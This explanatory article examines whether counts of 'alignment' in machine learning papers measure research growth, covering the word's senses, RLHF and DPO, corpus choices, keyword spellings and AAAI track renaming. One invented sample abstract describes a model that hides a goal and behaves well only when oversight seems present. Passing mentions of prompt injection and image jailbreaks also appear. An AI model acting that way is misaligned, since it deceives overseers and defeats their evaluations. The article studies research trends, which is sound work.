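# Counting "alignment" in machine learning papers: growth since 2022 and what the counts measure

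## What "alignment" means in machine learning papers

In artificial intelligence, alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend, or the values people hold. A small community concerned with very advanced AI began using the word in this sense around 2014. This usage spread through mainstream machine learning after 2022, when companies began to release language models that follow instructions. Researchers now use the word in paper titles, abstracts and keywords, and conference organisers use it in the names of workshops and submission categories. An easy way to measure how much research goes into the problem is therefore to search a collection of papers for the word and count the results.

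"Alignment" had technical meanings in several fields long before it had one in AI safety. A search for the word in 2026 mixes at least eight meanings, which limits what the counts can measure.

### Older technical senses

Most of the older senses come down to matching things up. The things differ a great deal.

- Word alignment, in machine translation, links each word of a sentence to its counterpart in the translation: English "house" to French "maison".
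- Sequence alignment, in biology, lines up strings of DNA or protein so that matching positions share a column: GATTACA over GA-TACA, where the dash marks a missing letter.
- Image-text alignment places pictures and sentences in one mathematical space, so that a photograph of a dog and the caption "a dog" get nearby coordinates.
- Domain or distribution alignment adjusts a model's internal features until data from two settings have similar statistics: X-rays from two hospitals with different scanners, say.
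- Entity alignment finds the entries in two databases that refer to the same thing: "Munich" in one and "München" in the other.
- Representational alignment concerns how far two systems, often a neural network and a human brain, encode the world in similar ways: people judge a cat to be more like a dog than like a truck, and the researcher checks whether the network's coordinates give the same order.

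These senses stayed in use after the newer ones appeared. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, built a translation system that searches the source sentence for the parts relevant to each output word, and they called the links it found "(soft-)alignments". A tutorial titled *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* appeared in 2022. Even the full phrase "the alignment problem" is ambiguous. *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation* (2020) cites a paper titled "On the alignment problem in multi-head attention-based neural machine translation", which is not about human values.

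Representational alignment causes the most confusion, because it too involves models and people. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues define it in *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more information processing systems agree. They list other names researchers have used for the same idea, including "concept alignment" and "model alignment", but many language-model researchers also use "model alignment" to mean preference tuning. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) has a section heading that describes models as "increasingly aligning to brains". *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023) cites "Human alignment of neural network representations", a paper about whether image models group pictures the way people do. A reader who saw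 only the cited paper's title could easily mistake it for AI safety research.

Counts of "alignment" also include its older senses, and the word was already spreading fast through scholarship before the AI sense was widely used. In July 2025 the linguist Mark Liberman, in Language Log's *Alignment*, ran a quick search of Google's research results and found about 19,000 references containing "alignment" for 1970–1974 and 1.22 million for 2010–2014. The number containing "results", which he used to check the general growth of the literature, less than quadrupled over the same period. His "alignment" figure for 2020–2024 is lower, at 967,000. These hit counts are crude, but any increase from the AI sense in those years isn't visible in them.

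### The AI sense

People who worried about machines more capable than humans had names for the problem before most computer scientists took an interest in it. One early name, "Friendly AI", came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit. The evidence for how "alignment" replaced it is mostly forum posts and recollections. According to *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, the new term goes back to a November 2014 essay in which Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, wrote of "the value alignment problem". Yudkowsky adopted "alignment" in 2015. Paul Christiano, who later led the 2017 work described below, used it in 2016 and afterward renamed his blog from "AI Control" to "AI Alignment". A newsletter took up the term in April 2018, and the Alignment Forum, a curated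 site for technical posts, opened that July.

Accounts differ on how MIRI got the word from Russell. A contributor to another LessWrong thread, *When was the term AI alignment coined*, dates MIRI's first paper with the term, "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests", to 2014. In the same thread, someone who refers to MIRI as "we" recalls that Russell suggested the word to the institute directly, and that the institute dropped "value" from the phrase so that readers would not think the whole problem was learning human values. *AI alignment*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia from the same circle, explains the metaphor with a rocket, which you still have to point somewhere after you have built it.

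The alignment research community was small and published much of its work outside journals and conferences. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) collected what they could find for *Understanding AI alignment research*, which came to 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 preprints. The combined count rose from fewer than 20 items in 2017 to more than 400 a year by 2022, partly because the forum opened in 2018. A search of machine learning papers from those years would have missed most of this work.

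The AI sense also has two meanings. It can mean getting a system to do what its maker intends, whether good or bad, or giving it goals that lead to good outcomes for everyone. *AI alignment is a dangerously overloaded term*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes calling the first "aimability" and the second "goalcraft", and claims that almost all technical work on alignment is really work on aimability. Another post there, *Don't call it AI alignment*, defends using "alignment" for the technical side but concedes that this conflicts with Russell's "value alignment". The definition at the start of this section covers both meanings, as most papers do without saying so.

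### The training sense: RLHF and DPO

In many recent papers, an "aligned" model is just one that has had preference tuning, or training on judgements of which outputs are better. Explanations of preference tuning mostly cover two methods, both of which start from comparisons between answers.

A raw language model learns to predict the next word of text from the internet, which is not the same as doing what a user asks. Fortune (2022) reported an example from Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI. Ask GPT-3, the company's language model of 2020, to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, and it may reply with more requests of the same kind, such as one to explain the big bang to a six-year-old. Lists of similar prompts are a plausible thing to find on a web page. Now suppose that a model produces two answers to that prompt:

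Answer A: "Some people flew to the Moon in a rocket. They walked around, picked up rocks and came home."

Answer B: "Please explain climate change to a six-year-old. Please explain the big bang to a six-year-old."

A labeller, someone paid to judge outputs, picks A. Preference tuning turns many thousands of such choices into a change in the model.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model with the help of an intermediate second model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors as labellers. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate demonstrations of good answers to some 13,000 prompts. Labellers then ranked four to nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four outputs yields six pairwise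 comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36.

From the comparisons the researchers fitted a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. The difference between two numbers gives the chance that a labeller prefers one answer to the other:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

If the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 0, it predicts that a labeller picks A about 88% of the time. If it had the scores the wrong way round, it would predict only 12%, and training would push the two scores strongly in the other direction. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 5 to both doesn't change it.

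The last step is reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The algorithm also subtracts a penalty when the model drifts too far from the version that imitated the demonstrations. Without the penalty, training can produce text that the reward model scores highly but people rate poorly. In the company's own tests, labellers preferred the output of the largest InstructGPT to that of the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time (±3 points).

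Direct preference optimization, or DPO, gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with the last stage of RLHF, high reward minus a penalty for drift, and used the known formula for its best solution. In that solution the model's probability for an answer equals the starting model's probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescaled so that all probabilities add up to one. Run the formula backwards and the reward falls out:

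$$r(\text{answer}) = \beta \log \frac{\text{probability under the new model}}{\text{probability under the starting model}} + \text{a constant for that prompt}$$

Here β sets how strongly the penalty constrains the model. The constant would take a great deal of computation, but it is the same for A and B, so it cancels out of the comparison. The language model therefore already contains a reward model, and the researcher can train it directly on the labellers' choices.

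For example, suppose the starting model gives answer A a probability of 1% and answer B 4%, and training moves both to 2%, doubling A's probability and halving B's. With β set to 1, the formulas imply an 80% chance that a labeller prefers A, up from 50% before training, when neither probability had moved. DPO therefore involves collecting pairs of answers with a human choice between them, then raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with the largest adjustments for the pairs the model currently orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that it did at least as well as RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a one-turn conversation, on models of up to 6 billion parameters. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) attributes its appeal to simpler implementation and steadier training.

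### How preference tuning came to be called alignment

The basic technique is older than its present name. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which was better. They fitted a reward function to the choices with the same formula as above, then trained the agent on it. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour. The title and abstract contain no form of the word "align". The body uses "misalignment" once, when the introduction mentions recent concerns about a gap between human values and the objectives of AI systems. The paper calls its method learning from human preferences. Researchers still used similar language four years later. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for the same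 approach, has "preference-based reinforcement learning" in its title, and its account of the method uses "align" only for fitting the reward function to a teacher's choices.

Ouyang and colleagues changed the vocabulary in 2022. Their abstract says that language models that produce untruthful, toxic or unhelpful outputs "are not aligned with their users". They present fine-tuning with human feedback as a way of aligning language models with user intent, and credit the technique to the 2017 paper. OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), went further and listed the 2017 paper among several years of the company's "alignment research". OpenAI applied that label in hindsight, but not arbitrarily, since Christiano and Leike worked on both the 2017 and 2022 papers and the 2017 introduction already raised the worry about machines with the wrong objectives.

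The label did come to cover less. Ouyang and colleagues say the definition of alignment has historically been "vague and confusing" and settle on models that are helpful, honest and harmless. In practice, they mainly measure how often labellers prefer one output to another. They acknowledge that the procedure aligns GPT-3 with the preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and themselves, and that the labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. They also grant that their approach does not directly address the problems that arise only with superhuman systems, but argue that RLHF is a building block in several proposals for solving them. Press coverage kept little of this caution. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) described "aligned" AI as meant to be more honest and less toxic, biased or inappropriate.

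Other researchers soon used the word as a plain technical term. *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (2023) describes InstructGPT's reward model as predicting an "alignment score". *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* (2023) cites "Less is more for alignment" and a paper on aligning a model with instructions it generated itself. Neither depends on human comparisons, so the training sense of the word had already spread beyond preference tuning. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook-style work, introduces DPO as an "alternative alignment method" without further comment. Whether such work should count as alignment research is contested.

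An exact search for "alignment" in titles and abstracts would miss the InstructGPT and DPO papers, while returning false matches from translation and neuroscience. The InstructGPT abstract has "aligned" once and "aligning" twice, and the DPO abstract has "align" twice. Neither abstract contains "alignment", and neither title has any form of the word.

### Three abstracts

The following abstracts are invented. Each contains "alignment", "human" and "model", so adding "human" or "model" to a search for "alignment" would not separate them.

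> We measure the alignment between 40 vision models and human similarity judgements on 5,000 photographs. Larger models classify images more accurately but show no better alignment. A simple linear transformation of each model's features closes most of the gap.

This is representational alignment. The paper is not about changing what the models do for users, and it would fit equally well in a psychology journal.

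> We propose a variant of DPO that gives less weight to comparisons on which human labellers disagree. Our model wins 61% of head-to-head comparisons against a standard baseline on two public benchmarks. The method improves alignment without extra training compute.

Here "alignment" means a higher win rate. The abstract would lose nothing if the authors wrote "response quality" instead.

> We train a language model to pursue a hidden goal and test whether standard alignment methods remove it. After preference tuning, the model behaves well when the prompt suggests human oversight but otherwise returns to the hidden goal. Evaluations that the model can recognise may therefore overstate safety.

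This paper studies catastrophic risk. It tests the same training technique that the DPO paper uses. A keyword count weights all three papers equally, at one each.

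## Counting the word in titles, abstracts and keywords

A keyword count is the number of papers in a corpus, or collection, whose title, abstract or author keywords contain a given word. Dividing it by the number of all papers in that corpus for the same year gives the word's share. Both are quick to produce once someone has chosen which papers and which parts of them to search, which exact string of letters to look for, and which total to divide by. Different choices can triple the result for the same topic in the same year.

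### Setting up the count

People who study AI publications mostly search conference proceedings, but they include different conferences and types of papers. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, a study of how AI safety and AI ethics papers treat racism, used 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025, excluding workshops and demos. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, covered twelve conferences over the same years, included workshops, demos and tutorials, and had 102,329 papers. Neither corpus includes preprints from arXiv, the free repository where many machine learning papers first appear. Roytburg and Miller excluded them because preprints skip peer review and many later become conference papers, which would be counted twice. That is sensible for most topics, but it misses more of the work on alignment,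 since the older alignment community published so much outside conferences.

Even corpora with the same description can differ. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted topics in 80,814 papers from five conferences between 2017 and 2025. Like Silva, they describe their papers as main-track only. The two studies have identical 2025 totals for two big machine learning conferences, with 3,703 papers at ICLR and 5,286 at NeurIPS. But for the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main conference on language processing, Khanbayov and Kurban have 4,547 papers and Silva has 1,698. The larger total probably includes Findings, ACL's companion volume, although Khanbayov and Kurban list it among their exclusions. They labelled 447 of their ACL 2025 papers "large language models", which is 9.8% of their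 total but would be 26% of Silva's.

The second decision is which field to search. Titles are short and miss a lot. Abstracts catch more, but databases don't always have them. Roytburg and Miller's starting bibliography lacked abstracts for most of their machine learning papers, so they filled the gaps from three other sources. They ended with abstracts for 97.7% of those papers, but only 94.8% at NeurIPS, which leaves 801 papers with only a title to search. These papers rarely match but still count in the denominator. If the gaps fall mostly in the early years, the share of matching papers appears to grow even if use of the word hasn't. Silva avoided this by dropping the 54 papers that had no usable abstract.

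The count depends on the exact search string. A search for "alignment" misses "aligned" and "aligning", as the InstructGPT and DPO abstracts showed. A search for the letters "align" anywhere in a word finds those forms, but it also matches "malignant" and so returns many papers on tumour images. A sensible compromise is to match whole words that begin with "align", though this still returns papers that use the word in its older senses.

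Adding a second word, as in "AI alignment", improves precision (the fraction of matched papers that are on the topic) but lowers recall (the fraction of on-topic papers that the search matches), because few authors write the full phrase when their readers know what they mean. Phrase searches also match papers that use the phrase only in passing. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), a review of the literature on "value alignment", started with 576 papers that cite four seed papers. It kept 94 of them (16%) after excluding those that used the term only in passing and limiting the sample to what the researchers had time to read. Because of the time limit, the 16% is not an estimate of precision, but it suggests that passing use is common.

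A search can use a long list of specific terms instead of one word. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) uses such a list to find AI papers in Scopus, a large database of scholarly literature, by searching titles, abstracts and author keywords. It started with 364 terms and removed the overly generic ones, leaving 203. Broad terms still dominated the results. The five most common, from "neural network" to "deep learning", account for about half of the 5.2 million matching papers since 2000. "Alignment" would be unlikely to survive a rule against generic words. Roytburg and Miller wrote 114 safety terms, including "reward hacking" and "shutdown problem", and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model check every paper that matched at least one. This left 6,442 of the 102,329 papers.

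The last decision is which total to divide the counts by, since the conferences have grown. The five in Khanbayov and Kurban's study accepted 8,733 papers in 2022 and 19,800 in 2025, so a word that appeared in a constant share of papers would have 2.3 times as many matches in 2025 as in 2022. It also matters whether the total is submitted or accepted papers. Paper Copilot, a site that compiles conference statistics, lists 11,672 submissions and 3,703 acceptances in its *ICLR 2025 Venue Overview*, and 19,809 and 5,343 in its *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview*. Submissions therefore grew by 70%, perhaps partly because papers have become easier to write, and acceptances by 44%.

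### What moves the share

Suppose all four decisions are sound. The share still mixes three quantities:

$$\text{share} = t \cdot r + (1 - t) \cdot f$$

Here t is the true share of papers on the topic, r is the chance that an on-topic paper uses the word, and f is the chance that an off-topic paper uses it. The first term covers the matches a researcher wants. The second covers the other matches, such as translation papers, image-text papers, and papers that mention alignment once in a closing sentence.

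In this invented example, a corpus contains 10,000 papers in each of two years, and 100 papers each year are about AI alignment, so t stays at 1%. By the second year, on-topic authors who used to write "learning from preferences" write "alignment" instead, and authors working on other topics have started using the word too.

| Per 10,000 papers (invented) | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
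| Papers on the topic (t) | 100 (1%) | 100 (1%) |
| Chance that an on-topic paper uses the word (r) | 30% | 80% |
| Chance that another paper uses it (f) | 3% | 8% |
| On-topic matches | 30 | 80 |
| Other matches | 297 | 792 |
| Share of papers that match | 3.27% | 8.72% |

The share rises by a factor of 2.7 even though there is no more research on the topic than before. A reader who assumed that r and f were constant and solved the formula for t would conclude that the topic had grown from 1% to 21% of all papers.

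If the vocabulary stays fixed and the research itself doubles, from 1% to 2%, the share rises only from 3.27% to 3.54%. The rise is small because each extra point of t adds only r minus f, or 0.27 points here, while each extra point of f adds almost a full point. When a topic is rare, the share depends largely on how the 99% of authors who work on something else use the word.

The obvious safeguard is to read a sample of the matches and see how many are on the topic. In this example it fails. Precision is 30 out of 327 in the earlier year and 80 out of 872 in the later one, which is 9.2% both times, because r and f rose in the same proportion. The researcher would find that precision had held steady, multiply it by the share, and report that on-topic papers had risen from 0.3% of the corpus to 0.8%. What's missing is recall:

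$$t = \frac{\text{share} \times \text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

Measuring recall, r, requires reading papers that did not match. In the earlier year, 70 of the 9,673 unmatched papers are on the topic, about one in 138. In the later year, 20 of 9,128 are, about one in 456. A reader would need to go through thousands of abstracts to estimate recall precisely, which is a good reason to be suspicious of keyword trends checked only for precision.

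The two published reasons for giving up on keywords correspond to the two error terms. Silva's reason concerns f. He or she used a language model to sort papers because "alignment" can also mean lining up two images of the same object. The reasons in *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) concern r. Xia, Zhu and colleagues found that a paper on large language models (LLMs) might contain none of the expected keywords in its title or abstract, and they thought it hard to write a complete list for a field that changes so quickly.

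In reality t has also risen. Under a narrow definition of AI safety, Silva's classifier puts the topic at 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 and 6.4% in 2025. With those values and the example's earlier vocabulary (r at 30% and f at 3%), the formula gives a keyword share that rises from 3.1% to 4.7%. A thirteenfold increase in the topic's share of papers would therefore raise the keyword share by about half. The invented example shows that growth in the word's use is a poor measure of growth in the research, and can overstate or understate it, but not that the growth is imaginary.

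### Yearly figures for "alignment"

A real yearly series for the formula could come from arXiv, OpenAlex (an open catalogue of scholarly works) or OpenReview (the site where ICLR and several other conferences handle submissions). A short search found no published yearly count of "alignment" in any of them for 2019 to 2026, though one may exist. Their records are open, so anyone could also make a count by stating a query and a denominator.

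The closest thing to a yearly count of the word is *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), which charts how often nine keywords appear in OpenAI's web articles and research publications from 2015 to 2025. "Alignment" and "responsible" both surge in the web articles after 2021. In the publications, "alignment" becomes a technical focus more recently than "policy" or "safety". The timing fits the release of InstructGPT, but OpenAI did as much as anyone to popularise the training sense of "alignment", so its vocabulary is a poor guide to how other researchers used the word.

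Khanbayov and Kurban's study, one of two large studies of AI papers that might have supplied the missing figures, gives no count for alignment or preference tuning in its text or tables, and neither is in its ranking of the top 20 topics. The study covers nine years of proceedings. Khanbayov and Kurban used software to extract the most characteristic phrases from each paper's title and, where available, the author's keywords. They then mapped the phrases to a controlled list of labels and counted papers per label per year. They mention alignment and preference tuning only when explaining the growth in reinforcement learning papers, from about 138 in 2017 to about 1,202 in 2025, with faster growth at the end. They suggest that work on LLM alignment and reasoning, through RLHF and related methods, set off a second wave. They present this as a hypothesis consistent with the timing and do not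 test it.

Their method for spotting new topics would also have trouble with "alignment". It flags a keyword only if the keyword first reached three papers a year within the previous three years and meets conditions on growth, size and spread across conferences. The recency condition is meant to separate new directions from old terms. "Interpretability" failed it because the word was already in use before 2020, even though papers on it later grew 4.4-fold. "Alignment" has appeared in machine translation papers for much longer, so a surge in the AI sense would almost certainly fail too.

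Xia and colleagues studied a wider corpus of 168,331 papers from 77 computer science conferences between 2019 and 2024. They used a small language model to identify papers about LLMs from their titles and abstracts, and found 503 for 2019, 2,027 for 2022 and 7,109 for 2024. They then embedded the abstracts, grouped them into 50 clusters by similarity, and had another model name each cluster. They report findings on adaptation, evaluation, reasoning, efficiency and applications such as robotics, but no trend for alignment or preference tuning. Any preference tuning papers may well be in a broader cluster, such as the one on adapting LLMs, and a count of clusters can't separate them out.

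Their yearly totals are still useful for comparison. The number of LLM papers grew 3.5-fold between 2022 and 2024. If a constant fraction of them used the word "alignment", matches from LLM papers would also grow 3.5-fold, even if LLM researchers' interests stayed the same. Yearly counts of "alignment" would therefore need to be divided by both the number of all papers and the number of LLM papers before anyone could say that interest in alignment had grown faster than interest in language models generally.

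### Google's hit counts

The only long series of figures for "alignment" on its own comes from Language Log's Google hit counts, which use "results" as the control word. The last column is calculated from those figures.

| Years | "alignment" | "results" | "alignment" per 100 "results" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–1999 | 363,000 | 546,000 | 66 |
| 2000–2004 | 644,000 | 799,000 | 81 |
| 2005–2009 | 1,080,000 | 856,000 | 126 |
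| 2010–2014 | 1,220,000 | 760,000 | 161 |
| 2015–2019 | 1,200,000 | 1,260,000 | 95 |
| 2020–2024 | 967,000 | 1,800,000 | 54 |

Taken at face value, the counts for "alignment" fell by 19% between the last two periods, and by over 40% relative to "results", during the years in which the AI sense took off. This fall is not evidence against the AI trend, because the search covers every field of scholarship, including genetics, engineering and management studies, and AI papers are too few to change the total much. Even if all 16,193 LLM papers that Xia and colleagues found had contained the word, they would make up only 1.7% of the 967,000.

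The periods are also too coarse, since the last one combines the years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with the two years after it.

The numbers are also doubtful. For 2005 to 2014, the table has more documents with "alignment" than with "results", which is hard to believe because nearly every empirical paper contains "results". The count for the control word also falls from 856,000 to 760,000 in a decade when scholarly publishing was expanding. Google's hit counts are rough estimates that can shift for reasons unrelated to the literature.

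### Author keywords and their spellings

Author keywords should exclude passing mentions, because authors choose them to describe what a paper is about. But authors can type whatever they like, and a simple tally treats every variant as a separate topic. Paper Copilot lists the eight most common keywords at ICLR for each year, exactly as typed. In 2025 and 2026, variants of just two topics filled nearly all of the eight places.

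| Keyword as typed | ICLR 2025 | ICLR 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Large Language Models | 488 | 1,053 |
| LLM | 321 | 726 |
| Large Language Model | 263 | 459 |
| large language models | 294 | 382 |
| LLMs | below the top eight | 329 |
| large language model | 169 | below the top eight |
| Reinforcement Learning | 236 | 796 |
| reinforcement learning | 200 | 404 |

The largest entry for 2026, "Large Language Models", accounts for 36% of the combined count of 2,949 for the five LLM spellings. That total overstates the number of papers, since one paper can list both "LLM" and "Large Language Models". Finding the true number would require checking the individual records and counting each paper once.

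The undercount distorts the trend because it differs between years. "Large Language Models" with capitals rose by 116% between the two years, while submissions grew by 70% and the same words in lower case rose by only 30%. A researcher who searched for the lower-case form would report that LLMs fell from 2.5% to 1.9% of ICLR submissions, and would also find a fall with accepted papers as the denominator. Reinforcement learning shows the same split, with the capitalised form more than tripling and the lower-case form doubling. Capitalisation doesn't indicate a different research topic, so the split reflects a change in how people fill in the form.

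"Alignment" is in neither list. The eighth entry in 2025 was "Diffusion Models", with a count of 161, and in 2026 it was "LLMs", with 329, so no single spelling of any alignment keyword can have exceeded those counts. But authors can write "alignment", "Alignment", "AI alignment", "LLM alignment", "value alignment", "safety alignment" or "preference alignment", and the total across all of them could be well above the count for any one.

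Variants of the LLM keyword can be merged mechanically by converting everything to lower case, removing plurals, and treating the abbreviation as the full phrase, but it is easy to miss some. Khanbayov and Kurban describe merging these spellings when they add up conferences, yet their overall ranking still lists "Large language model" first and "Large language models" second. The count depends heavily on how many labels are merged. In their 2025 data, the label "large language models" covers about 1,296 papers (6.5%), while all keywords containing "language model" cover 3,720 (19%).

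No mechanical rule works for alignment. Merging every keyword that contains the word would again group "sequence alignment" and "representational alignment" with RLHF, which raises f again. Someone has to decide which variants belong, and a fair number, such as "alignment" on its own, can't be classified without opening the paper.

### Words that language models favour

Researchers' increasing use of language models to help them write could also raise f. These models use some words unusually often, and "delve" is the best-known example. If "align" is another, sentences such as "our results align with earlier findings" would appear more often in abstracts on any subject, and a search for words that begin with "align" would count them all.

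Evidence for the general mechanism is good. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) compared the base version of Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, with a version that Meta had trained further, partly on human preferences. They gave each version the first half of 9,853 abstracts from 2020 in PubMed, a database of medical literature, and had it write the rest. The further-trained version used "nuanced" 51 times per million words, against 0.6 for the base model, and "underscore" 125 times against 4. It used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and all but one of these were also more common in its output than in the original second halves of the abstracts.

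The two versions differ in other ways besides preference training, so Juzek and Ward tested the cause separately. They generated pairs of abstracts similar in content and length, one with many of the favoured words and one with few, and had 400 people choose between them. Most of the participants were in African countries where English is widely used, similar to places where technology companies often hire labellers. After careless responses were discarded, 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 choices were for the version with more of the favoured words, a slight but statistically significant preference. Juzek and Ward argue that training on a very large number of such choices turns a slight preference into a strong habit.

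Juzek and Ward's study doesn't establish whether "align" is one of the affected words. The paper prints only the 20 words with the largest increases, and no form of "align" is among them. Even if one were, that would show only that one model uses the word more than the other, because Juzek and Ward compared two models, not published abstracts from different years. Showing that this has inflated keyword counts would require yearly frequencies from real papers.

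That test is feasible. Medical abstracts rarely discuss AI alignment, so a jump in "aligns" and "align" in PubMed after 2022 would be a fair measure of how much use of these words had risen for reasons unrelated to AI research. It would still combine language models' use of the words with people's own. The verb has also been spreading in ordinary institutional English, and Language Log's post mentions an autism research initiative called "Aligning Research to Impact Autism", part of a "Coalition for Aligning Science".

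Until someone runs it, searching for the exact noun is safer, because "alignment" doesn't match phrases like "Our results align with earlier findings" and so is less exposed to this kind of inflation. But the noun search misses more relevant papers, and it doesn't screen out everything of this sort. Juzek and Ward's own paper, for example, has "Alignment" in its title and keywords, and treats a model's overuse of "nuanced" as a sort of misalignment.

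## Conference tracks and workshops named for alignment

In recent years, several conferences have put "alignment" in the names of tracks, submission categories or workshops. Counting papers by these venue labels seems better than counting keywords in one respect. Authors choose which group to submit to, so a paper that mentions alignment once in its closing sentence isn't included by accident. However, organisers can add "alignment" to the name of an existing group, and the count then jumps from zero even if the group receives the same sort of paper as before.

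Relabelling is a change in the name of a line of work without a matching change in the work itself. To test for it at a conference, a researcher can compare the description in the call for papers, the people in charge, and the accepted papers before and after the name change. If only the name changed, these should stay much the same.

Suppose a conference renames its "trustworthy AI" category "alignment", and submissions to it rise from 60 to 100. A researcher reads all 100 and judges that 65 would have gone into the old category anyway, 20 are about preference tuning and would have gone under "language models" a year earlier, and 15 are on subjects the conference had not covered before. The count of papers labelled "alignment" has risen from 0 to 100, but only the last 15 are new to the conference.

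### AAAI's special tracks

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) runs a large general AI conference. Besides its main track, the conference has special tracks, each with its own chairs and call for papers. One special track related to alignment has run every year since 2023, under three different names.

| Conference | Track | Topics listed | Keywords offered | Chairs who also served the year before |
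|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Safe and Robust AI | 9 | 14 | new track |
| 2024 | Safe, Robust and Responsible AI | 12 | 18 | 3 of 5 |
| 2025 | AI Alignment | 8 | 12 | 0 of 5 |
| 2026 | AI Alignment | 8 | 12 | 2 of 3 |

AAAI's *Call for Papers for the Special Track on Safe and Robust AI* presented the 2023 track as new. The track's topics come largely from control engineering and statistics, and include formal methods (mathematical proofs that a system stays within set limits), anomaly detection, and decisions under uncertainty. The call mentions "catastrophic failures", but its examples are robots, medicine and other safety-critical systems, so the phrase refers to machines that break down in use. It has little to do with catastrophic-risk research on AI escaping human oversight.

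The track's scope grew modestly when its name changed in 2024. AAAI's *Call for the Special Track on Safe, Robust and Responsible AI* kept all nine topics and all 14 keywords from 2023. It added explainability, fairness, and problems of generative AI such as hallucination and prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in text that a model will read. All three chairs from 2023 stayed, and two more joined them. The 2024 track looks like an extension of the existing one, and "Responsible" describes the additions fairly.

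In 2025, AAAI's *Call for the Special Track on AI Alignment* started from the need to align the goals and actions of increasingly capable systems with human values. None of the 2024 topics carried over word for word. Of the 11 keywords besides "Other", robustness, safety constraints and interpretability have close counterparts in the 2024 list. The eight without one include value alignment, preference modelling, governance, superintelligence and scalable oversight, which means supervising systems whose work is too difficult or too plentiful for people to check directly. Formal methods, anomaly detection and privacy no longer have their own keywords.

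The new chairs came from different parts of the field, too. Two of the five worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and a third was Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the 2014 translation paper that used "alignment" for links between words.

AAAI also changed how reviewers judge the papers. In 2023 and 2024 it expected a fundamental contribution to safe and robust AI (and, in 2024, responsible AI) that applied to the complexity of the real world. In 2025 it gave reviewers four criteria: relevance to alignment, engagement with existing literature, novelty, and quality of evaluation. Under the second, reviewers consider whether a paper positions its work "within the field of AI Alignment" and discusses earlier approaches to the problem. A robustness researcher who wanted to enter the track would therefore have good reason to rewrite the introduction, and perhaps the abstract, in the language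 of alignment, which could raise the keyword count.

The alignment track may have replaced the safety track, but AAAI's own statements establish only that one followed the other. The call for 2025 never describes the alignment track as a replacement. The proceedings from AAAI (2025) list only two special tracks for that year, on social impact and on alignment, so the safety track had gone from the programme. The 2025 call also limits each author to 10 submissions across the main track and "two special tracks (AISI and SRRAI)", where SRRAI is the abbreviation of the 2024 safety track. The call for the 2026 conference, which AAAI (2025) published the following summer, has "AISI and AIA" in the same sentence. Somebody probably copied the 2025 line from older text without updating it, which would fit a replacement.

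The 2026 call otherwise repeats the topics, criteria and keywords of 2025, including a misspelling. Both calls list "corrigibility" (whether people can correct or shut down a system) as "Corribility", so an exact keyword search for the correct spelling would miss every paper that used the listed keyword.

The accepted papers give a more direct test. The list in AAAI's *Safe, Robust and Responsible AI* has 109 papers for 2024. Judging by their titles, several would suit either name:

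- "Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models" is about pictures that make a model produce answers it was trained to refuse. The 2025 call covers malicious misuse under robustness and security.
- "Human-Guided Moral Decision Making in Text-Based Games" would fit under value alignment.
- "Truth Forest: Toward Multi-Scale Truthfulness in Large Language Models through Intervention without Tuning" shares its aim with much of preference tuning, though not its method.
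- "Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback" would fit under safety constraints.

Calling most of the others alignment papers would be a stretch. They include "Towards Fairer Centroids in K-means Clustering", "Toward More Generalized Malicious URL Detection Models" and "Stability Analysis of Switched Linear Systems with Neural Lyapunov Functions". Only nine of the 109 titles mention language models. None contains "alignment" as a whole word, though one contains "Aligned" and another uses "Misalignment" in a spatial sense, about explanations of image classifiers.

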